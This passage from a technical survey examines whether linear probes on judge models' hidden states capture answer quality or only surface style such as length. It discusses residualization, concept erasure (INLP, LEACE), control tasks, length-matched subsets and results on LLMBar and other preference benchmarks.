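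The ratings also bunched near the top of the five-point scale. In 50.1 percent of pairs, Llama 3 70B gave a higher rating to the answer that GPT-4 preferred, and in another 42.5 percent it rated the two answers equally. Breaking those ties at random would give the judge an accuracy of about 71 percent, although it rated the worse answer higher in only about 7 percent of pairs.

Three scores avoid this loss. The first is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one:

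S = Σ n · p(n), summed over the ratings n

One way to score an answer is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability a judge model assigns to each. If the model gives one answer a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 5, and gives another answer chances of 90 and 10 percent, the most likely rating is 4 for both, but their weighted ratings are 4.4 and 4.1. A second score is the probability that the model replies "yes" when asked whether an answer is good. A third comes from a linear probe on the hidden state at the position where the model would begin to reply.

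The table shows average accuracy over ten collections of paired answers, with ties in the written ratings broken at random.

| Judge | Written rating, 1–10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Prometheus's output scores are low because it doesn't follow the prompts used to get them. Its probe still reached 0.73, so a judge's hidden states can predict preferences fairly well even when its output is unusable. Phi-4's probe, by contrast, beat the written rating but did no better than the weighted rating, which needs no training, so its lead over the written rating could come entirely from information already in the model's output probabilities.

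The probes did worse at predicting ratings than at picking the better of two answers. Phi-4's probes averaged a correlation of 0.46 to 0.47 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.59 for the model's written and weighted ratings. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on only two labels, good and bad, pushed the probes' scores towards the extremes.

Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, extend the weighted rating to all layers with a method named LAGER. LAGER calculates a score, or logit, for each rating token from the hidden state at every layer, not only the last, and combines the layers' logits:

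z(n) = Σ wₗ zₗ(n), summed over the layers l

where zₗ(n) is the logit for rating n at layer l and wₗ is that layer's weight. It then turns the combined logits into probabilities and calculates the weighted rating as before. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which uses LAGER for comparison, explains that the layer weights are either equal or tuned on 1,000 labelled examples.

Lai and colleagues found that middle-to-upper layers often matched human ratings better than the last layer did. On three collections of rated answers, LAGER, which combines layers, improved the rank correlation with the reference ratings by up to 7.5 percent over the best alternative. The version with equal weights uses no labels, so it can't learn raters' stylistic preferences from them. The tuned version learns only one weight per layer, so it has much less room to learn these preferences than a probe with thousands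 of weights. Any preference for long or formatted answers would therefore have to come mainly from the judge model. This makes LAGER a cleaner test of what the model itself represents than a supervised probe is, but the model's own ratings may be biased, and combining layers doesn't correct that.

### Learning another model's taste

Most of the probes depend on labels, which often come from another language model. Girrbach and colleagues trained one set of probes on preferences derived from GPT-4's ratings. They trained another set without ratings, labelling answers from stronger models, such as GPT-OSS 120B, as good and answers from weaker ones, such as Llama-3.2 3B, as bad.

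A probe trained on answers from strong and weak models can do well by recognizing which model wrote an answer. Sarfati and colleagues' probes could distinguish GPT-4o's fiction from GPT-4.1's, so the differences between strong and weak models are probably easy to detect too. Probes trained this way and probes trained on GPT-4's preferences did about equally well on paired answers, but the former did worse when Girrbach and colleagues used the probes to rank answers from 22 models to the same prompts. With Phi-4, their rank correlation with a ranking by GPT-5-Mini was 0.33, compared with 0.43 for the probes trained on GPT-4's preferences and 0.38 for written ratings.

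This may show that recognizing strong models is a poor substitute for judging answers. But GPT-4 and GPT-5-Mini come from the same company and may favour similar answers, which would give an advantage to the probes trained on GPT-4's preferences. Girrbach and colleagues also tried human votes from a public chatbot arena, but found the signal too weak to be useful.

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies even more on a single model's scores. The researchers had Llama-3-8B answer mathematics and science questions, and DeepSeek-V3 score the answers from 1 to 5 for consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. They trained probes on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict DeepSeek's scores. Their method, INSPECTOR, combines the hidden states of all the tokens at each layer, for example by averaging them, compresses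 the result to 50 numbers, and searches for the best combination of layers and classifier.

The probes usually beat the judgments the small models generated by a wide margin. On the simpler task of distinguishing high scores (4 or 5) from low ones, the probes' F1 ranged from 64 to 96 percent. Li and colleagues propose that judging an answer takes less capacity than writing one, so a small model can represent a judgment that it can't express well.

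However, the probes may have learned to predict DeepSeek's preferences rather than quality. Li and colleagues treat its scores as correct, though they acknowledge that relying on a single rater may introduce bias. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared 42 LLM judges with human raters on texts in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58 to 66 percent as much as people agreed with each other. Most of this gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. A probe that imitates one judge would therefore probably agree with other judges, but not necessarily with people. For mathematics, researchers could check the logic and factual accuracy probes against answer keys instead of DeepSeek's scores.

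The datasets were also very small. DeepSeek scored answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and gave 97 percent of them the top score for fluency and only 17 the lowest. To balance the scores, Li and colleagues kept 17 answers at each score, which left 17 in total for testing. A single answer therefore changes accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and the search over many combinations may have favoured lucky results.

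They also trained probes on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, a harder dataset, and vice versa. The table gives F1 in percent for Qwen3-1.7B on high and low scores.

| Criterion | GSM8K, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K, trained on MATH | MATH, trained on MATH | MATH, trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 76.1 | 35.8 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| Logic | 72.8 | 27.2 | 83.7 | 62.9 |
| Informativeness | 72.1 | 60.4 | 85.5 | 45.0 |
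| Fluency | 88.3 | 41.6 | 92.7 | 23.6 |
| Factual accuracy | 81.3 | 36.7 | 73.4 | 62.2 |

Every transfer score is lower than the corresponding score within a dataset, though Li and colleagues describe the results as comparable. Always answering "low" would get an F1 of about 45 percent, and six of the ten probes did no better. The 23.6 percent for fluency is what a probe would get by calling all 27 test answers good. Such a probe could still rank the answers sensibly but have its cut-off in the wrong place, because F1 doesn't measure ranking.

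### Creative writing and scores below chance

*JudgeBreak*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, makes the largest claims for probes. It compares them with judges and with reward models, which are language models trained on preferences to give an answer a single score, across 95 settings that include creative writing, summaries, safety, ten languages and 33 genres. Probes on Qwen3-32B picked the better text 78.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge. Despite their higher average, the probes came first in only 43 of the 95 settings.

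The gap was widest on creative writing annotated by experts. The probes reached 96 percent, while the reward models reached 11 to 15 percent and preferred the worse text on all 14 of the experts' criteria. *JudgeBreak* suggests that reward models may learn a signal opposite to expert taste.

The reward models pick the better text only 11 to 15 percent of the time, which is so far below chance that they must be responding to a consistent difference between the better and worse texts, but in the wrong direction. Always picking the text with the lower reward score would be right 85 to 89 percent of the time, not much below the probe's 96 percent.

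The strength of this evidence about taste depends on how the better and worse texts were produced. If professional writers wrote the better texts and a language model wrote the worse ones, a probe could reach 96 percent by recognizing machine-written prose. Reward models might rank such pairs backwards because they learned to favour the smooth, orderly style of chatbot answers. A probe could use a similar shortcut if the better texts were experts' edits of machine-written drafts. If both texts in each pair came from the same kind of writer, under the same conditions, the result would be much stronger evidence that hidden states represent literary merit. The inversion on all 14 criteria is consistent with reliance on a single cue, but also with experts preferring the same texts on every criterion.

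The probes also learned from labelled examples in each setting, an advantage that most of the competing methods lacked. The gap narrowed on some tasks when GPT-5.4 received a prompt optimized with the tool DSPy. Choosing the probe's layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the probe on held-out examples, raised its accuracy by 8 points on average, as much as its overall lead. The best layers in one model didn't carry over to models of a different design.

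No method did well where people disagreed. Accuracy never exceeded 57 percent on PRISM, which collects preferences across cultures, or on creativity judgments from Chatbot Arena. Raters who apply different standards can disagree about which answer is better, so a low score on these datasets doesn't show that hidden states lack information about quality. A high score on other datasets doesn't show that they contain it either, because raters can agree on a preference for style as well as substance.

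### Why a probe can beat the verdict

Rounding in the written ratings explains part of the probes' lead over them, as the results for Phi-4 show. Training explains another part, because a supervised probe is trained on the preferences of a particular group of raters, while an ordinary judge model has to infer them. A probe may therefore be more useful than a written rating without detecting any quality that the judge misses.

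Neither explanation applies to Maiya and colleagues' unsupervised probes, whose direction was found without using preferences. The probes also beat a baseline that used the model's probabilities in both orders instead of a rounded verdict. This is good evidence that hidden states can contain information about human preferences that is missing from the verdict. On ROCStories, where the label marks which ending fits the story, the same kind of direction reached an F1 of 0.98 to 0.99. So it can track whether a text makes sense, unless the wrong endings also have a recognizable style. On summaries and stories, where the labels are ratings, it reached only 0.70 to 0.77, and raters' taste for style could account for some of that.

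Maiya et al., Girrbach et al. and Li et al. did not compare their probes with a surface baseline. Li et al. did train RoBERTa, an older encoder, directly on the texts, but its F1 of 44 to 47 percent is about what always answering "low" would give. It probably learned nothing from so few examples, so its failure doesn't show that surface features were useless. A baseline using the lengths and formatting of the two answers would be a better test. Mukherjee and Sitaram did part of this by measuring how well length alone predicts the human label.

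## Statistical methods for separating quality from style

To compare a probe fairly with a surface baseline, researchers fit both to the same training texts and test both on the same new texts. If the probe does better, it uses information that the baseline's features miss, but that information may still be about style.

### Surface baselines

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, show how well a baseline can predict ratings with almost no relevant information. They used UltraFeedback, in which four language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 rates every answer from 1 to 10. They averaged the four ratings for each of 10,000 prompts, then described each prompt, without its answers, using 55 linguistic features such as word count and how often nouns or direct objects appeared. A predictor given only these features distinguished prompts in the top quarter of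 average ratings from those in the bottom quarter with an AUC of 0.799.

The predictor had no access to the answers. It may have detected difficult tasks, since prompts with many numerals, line breaks and technical terms tended to get lower-rated answers. A probe given both prompts and answers could separate highly rated exchanges from poorly rated ones just as well without having learned anything about the answers. Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

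When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the ratings from other prompts in the collection, its AUC was below 0.5, even with ten examples. A predictor trained only on surface features can thus beat a language model's stated judgment, so a probe that beats a judge's verdict may also be relying only on surface features.

The study reports the AUC only without controlling for prompt length, but it reports correlations between individual features and ratings both with and without that control. It also repeats the analysis on 2,000 prompts from HelpSteer2, where people rated the answers.

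| Feature of the prompt | GPT-4 ratings, before | GPT-4 ratings, after | Human ratings, before | Human ratings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.257 | 0.024 | 0.150 | −0.017 |
| Line breaks and other whitespace | −0.308 | −0.197 | −0.127 | −0.010 |
| Technical or unknown words | −0.248 | −0.153 | −0.077 | 0.052 |
| Numerals | −0.233 | −0.136 | −0.172 | −0.116 |

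Varied vocabulary was associated with higher ratings mainly because longer prompts repeat more words and also got lower ratings. After controlling for prompt length, the other features still predicted GPT-4's ratings, but only numerals were still clearly associated with lower human ratings.

A baseline with few features, such as the three in Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's study, is easy to beat. But a baseline that counts every word can be too strong, because it could learn that answers about Everest containing "70" get high ratings, which is closer to checking facts than to measuring style.

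### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Huang and colleagues used shuffled grades to check that their essay probes weren't succeeding by chance. In the brain-imaging study *Decoding the future from past experience*, the real accuracy beat 97.5 percent of 10,000 shuffled results for 10 of 12 participants after training, but only 2 before.

Shuffling grades only among texts of similar length can expose a probe that relies on length, because it keeps the link between length and grades, which ordinary shuffling breaks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for position. Its probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position.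 A probe that used only position would then do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

A probe may also memorize a task instead of reading the answer from a hidden state. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses this problem with a control task. In the real task, probes assigned words to 45 grammatical categories using hidden states from ELMo, an older language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random category, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn this only by recognizing words and memorizing their categories. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

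| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it could also memorize almost all the random categories. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognize.

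Critics doubt that random categories are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task simply memorizes each word's category, whereas in real language a word's category can depend on context, as when "love" is a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that appeared highly selective on other evidence scored 74.48 percent on a control task, which would have made it the least selective method compared. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using the probe, so that a probe that has to memorize scores worse.

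In a control task for essays, a researcher could assign a random grade to each author or source. Assigning one to each essay wouldn't work, because a probe can't memorize the grade of an essay it has never seen. If the probe predicted the random grades well on new texts from the same sources, it could be recognizing sources in the real task too. High selectivity, meaning much better performance on real grades than on random ones, doesn't rule out a probe that reads only length, because such a probe would do well on the real grades and badly on the random ones.

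### Matched texts and rewrites

Another approach is to choose texts in which length doesn't vary with quality, as Fleckenstein and colleagues did for their trainee teachers. A researcher can sort a collection into length bands and draw equal numbers of good and bad texts from each. The result depends on which texts are drawn, so it helps to repeat the process. In *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions*, researchers repeated a brain-imaging analysis on 100 balanced subsets.

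*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tested, after each correction, whether the confounds alone, sex and recruitment site, could still predict drinking. The equivalent test for essays is to predict grades from length alone, which should be no better than guessing after matching. The hidden states may still encode length, but length no longer helps the probe predict grades.

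Matching good and bad texts by length can discard many texts. If quality and length correlate at 0.8 and both follow a bell curve, only about 10 percent of texts are better but shorter than average. Keeping equal numbers of good and bad texts in each of two length bands, short and long, retains about 41 percent of the collection. Length still varies with quality inside each band, and narrowing the bands to reduce this discards more texts.

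Rewrites create the missing combinations. In the Everest example, two edits to the plain, true reply would distinguish a probe for correctness from a probe for formatting:

| Edit | Correctness probe | Formatting probe |
|---|---|---|
| Change "70" to "100" | Score falls | Score stays the same |
| Add a heading and bold type | Score stays the same | Score rises |

Such clean edits are harder to make to a whole essay. A model that rewrites an essay may change its argument or add stylistic patterns of its own, so people need to check the results. A change of style can also improve some qualities of the essay, such as its clarity.

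### Auditing a dataset for style

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used both style baselines and rewrites to check their dataset, which tests whether reward models prefer answers that suit a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 2,830 pairs of answers, with instructions to meet the user's criteria in one answer and avoid them in the other.

The researchers trained two classifiers to distinguish suitable from unsuitable answers by style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used five measures such as length and punctuation. They also had another language model paraphrase every answer and tested six reward models on both versions. The ranges below show how the classifiers' results varied across the dataset's three subject areas and how the reward models' averages varied across the six models.

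| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Function words | 61.4–65.0% |
| Length, punctuation and similar measures | 62.4–64.9% |
| Reward models, original answers | 59.5–68.0% |
| Reward models, paraphrased answers | 58.3–67.1% |

Style alone distinguished the answers about as well as the reward models did, although Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably distinguish them and that reward models don't rely on superficial cues. The style classifiers seem to have judged answers one at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. If their scores followed a bell curve with equal spread for both kinds of answer, 65 percent accuracy on single answers would correspond to about 71 percent on pairs. This doesn't prove that the reward models used style, because only the classifiers learned from this dataset.

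Paraphrasing changed no reward model's accuracy by more than 2.1 percentage points, which is good evidence that they don't depend on exact wording. But a paraphrase can preserve differences in length or number of sentences. The paper also reports that the two answers in a pair shared fewer words after paraphrasing, and takes this as a sign that the stylistic traces had gone, but it may instead mean that the answers' styles had become more different. Retraining the style classifiers on the paraphrases would test this more directly.

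The answers also differed in general quality. On a five-point scale, people rated the suitable answers 4.89 to 4.97 for helpfulness and the unsuitable ones 4.30 to 4.55. A reward model could therefore choose correctly without using style or the user's preferences.

### Residualization

Residualization keeps every text and subtracts what the surface features predict. For a hidden state h and a list of surface features f, the researcher fits a linear regression and keeps the remainder:

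h′ = h − (a + Bf)

Here a is a constant and B contains the weights that predict each number in h from the features. Researchers then train the probe on h′ instead of h. They can also residualize the grades, and some have applied the method to models that act as judges. Neuroscientists use it on brain recordings. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* removes eight confounds, including the brightness of an image, and *Family lexicon* removes the length of a name. The second study fitted each regression to the training data alone, so that no information from the test data could reach the model through the regression.

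Suppose quality and length correlate at 0.8, and let q and ℓ stand for them, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Then

q = 0.8ℓ + r

where r is the part of quality that length doesn't predict linearly. Length accounts for 0.8² = 64 percent of the variance in quality, so removing it leaves 1 − 0.64 = 36 percent.

The meaning of the other 64 percent depends on why good answers are longer. An answer that is 2 standard deviations longer than average and rated 1.6 standard deviations higher has an r of 0, the same as an average answer. If it's longer because it explains more, residualization has removed its entire advantage and ranks it below an average-length answer rated only 0.5 standard deviations above average. If raters gave it credit for padding, the adjustment is appropriate.

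The correlations can't show which explanation is right. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that a confounder and a mediator (a step through which one variable affects another) can produce the same correlations and require the same statistical test. Telling the explanations apart would require changing the amount of content and the amount of padding separately.

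Linear residualization also misses nonlinear effects. Suppose a third of answers have 50 words, a third have 100 and a third have 150, and raters give them grades of 3, 5 and 3 because they like medium-length answers. The best-fit line through these grades is flat, so subtracting it removes none of the effect of length. A probe that detects medium length could still predict every grade. Adding squared length to the regression would fix this example, but a more flexible adjustment can also remove more of the real quality that varies with length.

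Word counts are nearly exact, but measures of formality or fluency are not. Suppose a grade, a probe's score and a researcher's measure of formality each correlate at 0.8 with true formality and have nothing else in common. Any two of them will correlate at 0.64. After controlling for measured formality, the correlation between the grade and the probe's score is

(0.64 − 0.64²) / (1 − 0.64²) = 0.39

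even though the probe reads only formality. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016), Westfall and Yarkoni show that tests can produce false positives of this kind in nearly 100 percent of cases when samples are large and measures are moderately reliable. Collecting more texts makes the problem worse, because it makes the spurious correlation easier to detect.

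Subtraction can even add information about a confound, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues describe in *Confound-leakage* (2022). Suppose one number in the hidden state is 0 for almost every text. If the regression subtracts 0.01 per word, that number becomes −2 for a typical 200-word text and −3 for a typical 300-word text. A nonlinear probe could then recover length from a number that hardly reflected it before. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) suggests checking for this by shuffling the features (here, assigning hidden states to texts at random) and then running the whole analysis. If the probe still beats chance, the adjustment may be leaking information.

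### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure edits hidden states so that a linear probe can't detect a chosen property. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the property, then removes the direction that the classifier uses, as Maiya and colleagues did with their probe. It repeats both steps on the edited vectors until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common category.

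Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender associations from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent.

INLP may also remove more than the chosen property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) finds that a probe gives some weight to other features even in a setup designed to help it learn only the chosen property. So if INLP is used to remove length, it could also remove some information about quality.

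*LEACE* (2023) proves that many rounds aren't necessary. For a property with categories, such as formatted and plain, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same in every category, or equivalently, the hidden state and the categories have zero covariance. This holds for convex losses, which include those researchers normally use to fit linear probes. The result helps explain why, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), removing the difference between two group averages in a single step worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining information less.

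LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest average squared change that meets this condition:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

LEACE subtracts the mean μ from the hidden state x, then applies W to give every direction equal variance. It uses P to keep only the part that covaries with the property, uses W⁺ to return that part to the original scale, and subtracts it from x. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase part-of-speech information from BERT, while INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance.

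Residualizing the hidden states also gives zero covariance with the measured features, at least on the training texts. Residualization requires those features for every new text, while LEACE, once fitted, requires only the hidden state. Neither method avoids the problem in the worked example. If a hidden state contained only q and ℓ, LEACE would leave just q − 0.8ℓ, which has the same 36 percent of the variance.

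The guarantee has other limits:

- It applies to the whole collection, and a linear predictor may still detect the property within a group. *LEACE* reports an experiment that removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. In classifying professions, the gap in accuracy between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors. Someone who erases length and then trains a quality probe could have the same problem.
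- For a continuous property such as length, it covers only squared error. A classifier might still be able to pick out texts with more than 200 words.
- It doesn't cover AUC, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Suppose four plain texts score 0, 0, 0 and 4, while four formatted ones all score 1. Both groups average 1, but a random formatted text outranks a random plain one 75 percent of the time.

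A newer method, SPLINCE, removes a property, such as length, from hidden states while preserving their covariance with the task label, such as a grade. This might preserve more information about quality, but it can't work if the hidden states' covariances with grade and with length point in exactly the same direction.

### When quality and style never separate

The worked example leaves 36 percent of the variance in quality because some answers are good but short, or long but bad. As the correlation rises, there are fewer such answers, and it takes more texts to estimate the effect of quality with the same precision. In an ordinary regression on quality and length, the required number grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation:

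| Correlation between quality and length | Variance in quality left | Texts needed, compared with no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 times |
| 1 | 0% | No number is enough |

When quality and length have a correlation of 1 in the data, a quality probe and a length probe can give identical scores, as the correctness and formatting probes did on the training texts in the Everest example. The same applies to any combination of style features that always matches quality in the data. No baseline, adjustment or analysis of the hidden states can then separate the two. Researchers have to collect or write texts that break the pattern, such as good short answers and polished false ones. A different corpus helps only if it has a different relationship between quality and style.

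### What each control permits

These controls support different conclusions about what researchers can decode, from weakest to strongest. None of them shows that a model uses the information.

| Control | What a successful result supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe's accuracy isn't due to chance | Any confound |
| Control task | The probe isn't merely memorizing words or sources | Any confound that the hidden states encode |
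| Surface baseline | The hidden states predict the label better than the measured features do | Style that the baseline misses |
| Residualization or linear erasure | Some of the predictive information isn't a linear effect of the measured features | Nonlinear effects, measurement error, unmeasured style |
| Matched texts | The probe doesn't depend on the matched features, whatever the form of their effect | Unmatched features, differences within bands |
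| Rewrites that separate content from style, checked by people | The probe responds to the intended difference in content | Traces left by the rewriting, differences from ordinary texts |

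## Controlled tests in which surface cues mislead

Better answers usually also look better, so separating quality from style requires pairs in which the better answer looks worse. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents *LLMBar*, a dataset that includes such pairs and tests language models that judge chatbot answers. In each of its 419 pairs, one answer follows the user's instruction better than the other. One hundred pairs are ordinary, and in the other 319, the adversarial set, the worse answer tends to have a more polished tone, more detail or better formatting.

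### Building the adversarial set

The largest group, 134 pairs, comes from near-miss instructions. For the instruction "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4", Zeng and colleagues found a similar one in the same dataset, on how to calculate the surface area of a cube. A weak model, LLaMA-7B, answered the first instruction with 144, which the researchers corrected to 96. The competing answer was the dataset's stored answer to the second instruction, a two-sentence explanation that ends with the formula 6s². It looks more helpful than a bare "96", but it doesn't give the area the user asked for.

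For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the near-miss instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For 47 pairs, GPT-4 wrote an answer that looks right but isn't useful, and the researchers wrote the last 46 by hand. In one of these, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The better answer is "There was an independence referendum", and the worse one is a paragraph about the region that doesn't mention the vote.

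To keep the hardest pairs, Zeng and colleagues then had four judges based on ChatGPT compare each pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. Two experts agreed on 95 percent of a sample of 60.

With a plain prompt, ChatGPT chose the better answer in 32.0 percent of the adversarial pairs, but the filter had selected pairs that ChatGPT got wrong. Judges that make similar errors will also do badly on these pairs, so a score below 50 percent doesn't show how often a judge errs on ordinary answers. GPT-4 reached 73.1 percent with a plain prompt and 82.8 percent with the best one. When the prompt contained rules for judging, asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy from 80.8 to 76.6 percent, and in that reasoning it often favoured the more polished answer.

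### Fifty judges on the adversarial set

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 50 judges on these pairs and trained two kinds of probe on the hidden states just before each judge's verdict. The lens probe takes the model's final step, which normally turns the last hidden state into word scores, and applies it to every layer. This gives the probe one number per layer, which is that layer's provisional verdict. The residual-stream probe uses more of the hidden states, compressed to 48 numbers. They trained both probes on some adversarial pairs and tested them on others.

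| Method | Accuracy on the adversarial set |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 0.483 |
| Verdict, averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
| Always choose the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Lens probe | 0.758 |
| Residual-stream probe | 0.846 |

When verdicts were averaged over both answer orders, 72 percent of the judges scored below chance. Averaging lowered their accuracy because a preference for the first or second position had partly hidden their preference for longer answers. The probes did more than reverse the judges' verdicts, since always choosing the answer a judge rejected would be right only 54 percent of the time.

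The probes could still have learned to pick the shorter answer. That rule is more accurate than the lens probe, and the residual-stream probe is more accurate than the rule by only 0.047, or about 15 of the 319 pairs. If hidden states encode length, training on adversarial pairs would encourage a probe to learn this rule.

Mukherjee and Sitaram answer this objection with two controls. First, they used residualization to subtract what could be predicted from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The residual-stream probe then scored 0.686, compared with 0.507 for the same procedure with shuffled labels. Second, on a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 0.684 and the verdict scored 0.482.

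The second control is more convincing because it doesn't assume that length has a linear effect. But the better answer is the longer one in only about 64 of the 319 pairs, so a subset with equal numbers of both kinds could have at most about 128 pairs. The standard error would then be about 0.04. Adding judges doesn't reduce this error much, because all 50 read the same pairs. Even so, 0.684 would be more than four standard errors above chance.

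Length therefore can't explain all of the probe's success on *LLMBar*, but authorship is harder to rule out. In the 134 pairs from near-miss instructions, LLaMA-7B wrote the better answer, sometimes with corrections, while the worse one came from a stronger model or a person. In the next 92 pairs, ChatGPT wrote the worse answer. A probe could learn to prefer the writing of weaker models, and neither control would necessarily prevent this. It could instead check whether each answer responds to the right instruction, which is what Zeng and colleagues wanted to measure. Having the same model write both answers would help separate these explanations.

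A probe trained on ordinary pairs has less opportunity to learn the quirks of the adversarial set. Maiya and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B this way, and the probes mostly held up better than prompted verdicts on the misleading subsets. This is better evidence that some of the information is about following instructions. The probes still lost accuracy, however, which suggests they had also learned to use misleading cues.

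### The same judges on eight benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on seven other human preference datasets. For each one, they calculated a surface-confound score, which is the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict the preferred answer from the two answers' lengths alone. A score of 0.5 means that length doesn't help predict which answer people preferred.

| Benchmark | Length only (confound score) | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
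|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| *LLMBar*, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
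| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The lens probe beats the single-order verdict on every benchmark, by 0.117 on average. The gain is largest where length best predicts the human label, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the gain and the confound score. Mukherjee and Sitaram take this to mean that hidden states are most worth reading where surface features cause wrong verdicts.

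A probe that read only length, with exactly the same accuracy as the length classifier, would produce the same pattern. Its gains over the verdict would be 0.34 on RewardBench 2, 0.32 on LLMBar, 0.08 on the easy RewardBench pairs, and between −0.06 and 0.02 on the other five. The rank correlation between these gains and the confound score would be about 0.93, so the observed correlation of 0.90 doesn't show whether the probe recovers hidden judgments or measures length.

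Mukherjee and Sitaram ran several checks on the correlation. It remained at 0.90 after they adjusted for the judges' accuracy, stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when they left out any one benchmark, and reached 0.95 when they used scores from one run to predict gains in another. The pattern is stable on these benchmarks, but a probe that measures length could pass all of these checks.

The residual-stream probe beats the length classifier on seven of the eight benchmarks, by 0.064 on average across all eight. It must therefore use something besides length, but that information may already be reflected in the verdict. Where length is almost useless, the probe scores 0.003 above the verdict in both orders on JudgeBench, 0.039 above it on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.027 below it on HH-RLHF. Of these, only the result on PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels answers for safety, suggests a real gain.

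JudgeBench gives the least support to the idea that judge models encode correct assessments that their verdicts don't reflect. The probe reaches 0.548 there and the verdict 0.545. The models may not distinguish better answers from worse ones, so a probe has nothing to recover. A probe trained on too few examples could also miss information that is there.

The paper gives residualized figures for only two of the eight benchmarks. Its appendix reports that the signal remains after residualization on four benchmarks, but gives a number only for RewardBench 2, where the residualized probe beats shuffled labels by 0.086. On that benchmark, the nine surface features alone predict the label with an accuracy of 0.980. On the four benchmarks, removing all nine features had almost the same effect as removing length alone, to within 0.005, so residualization controlled for little besides length. The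 remaining signal could still include tone, fluency and the characteristic style of a particular chatbot.

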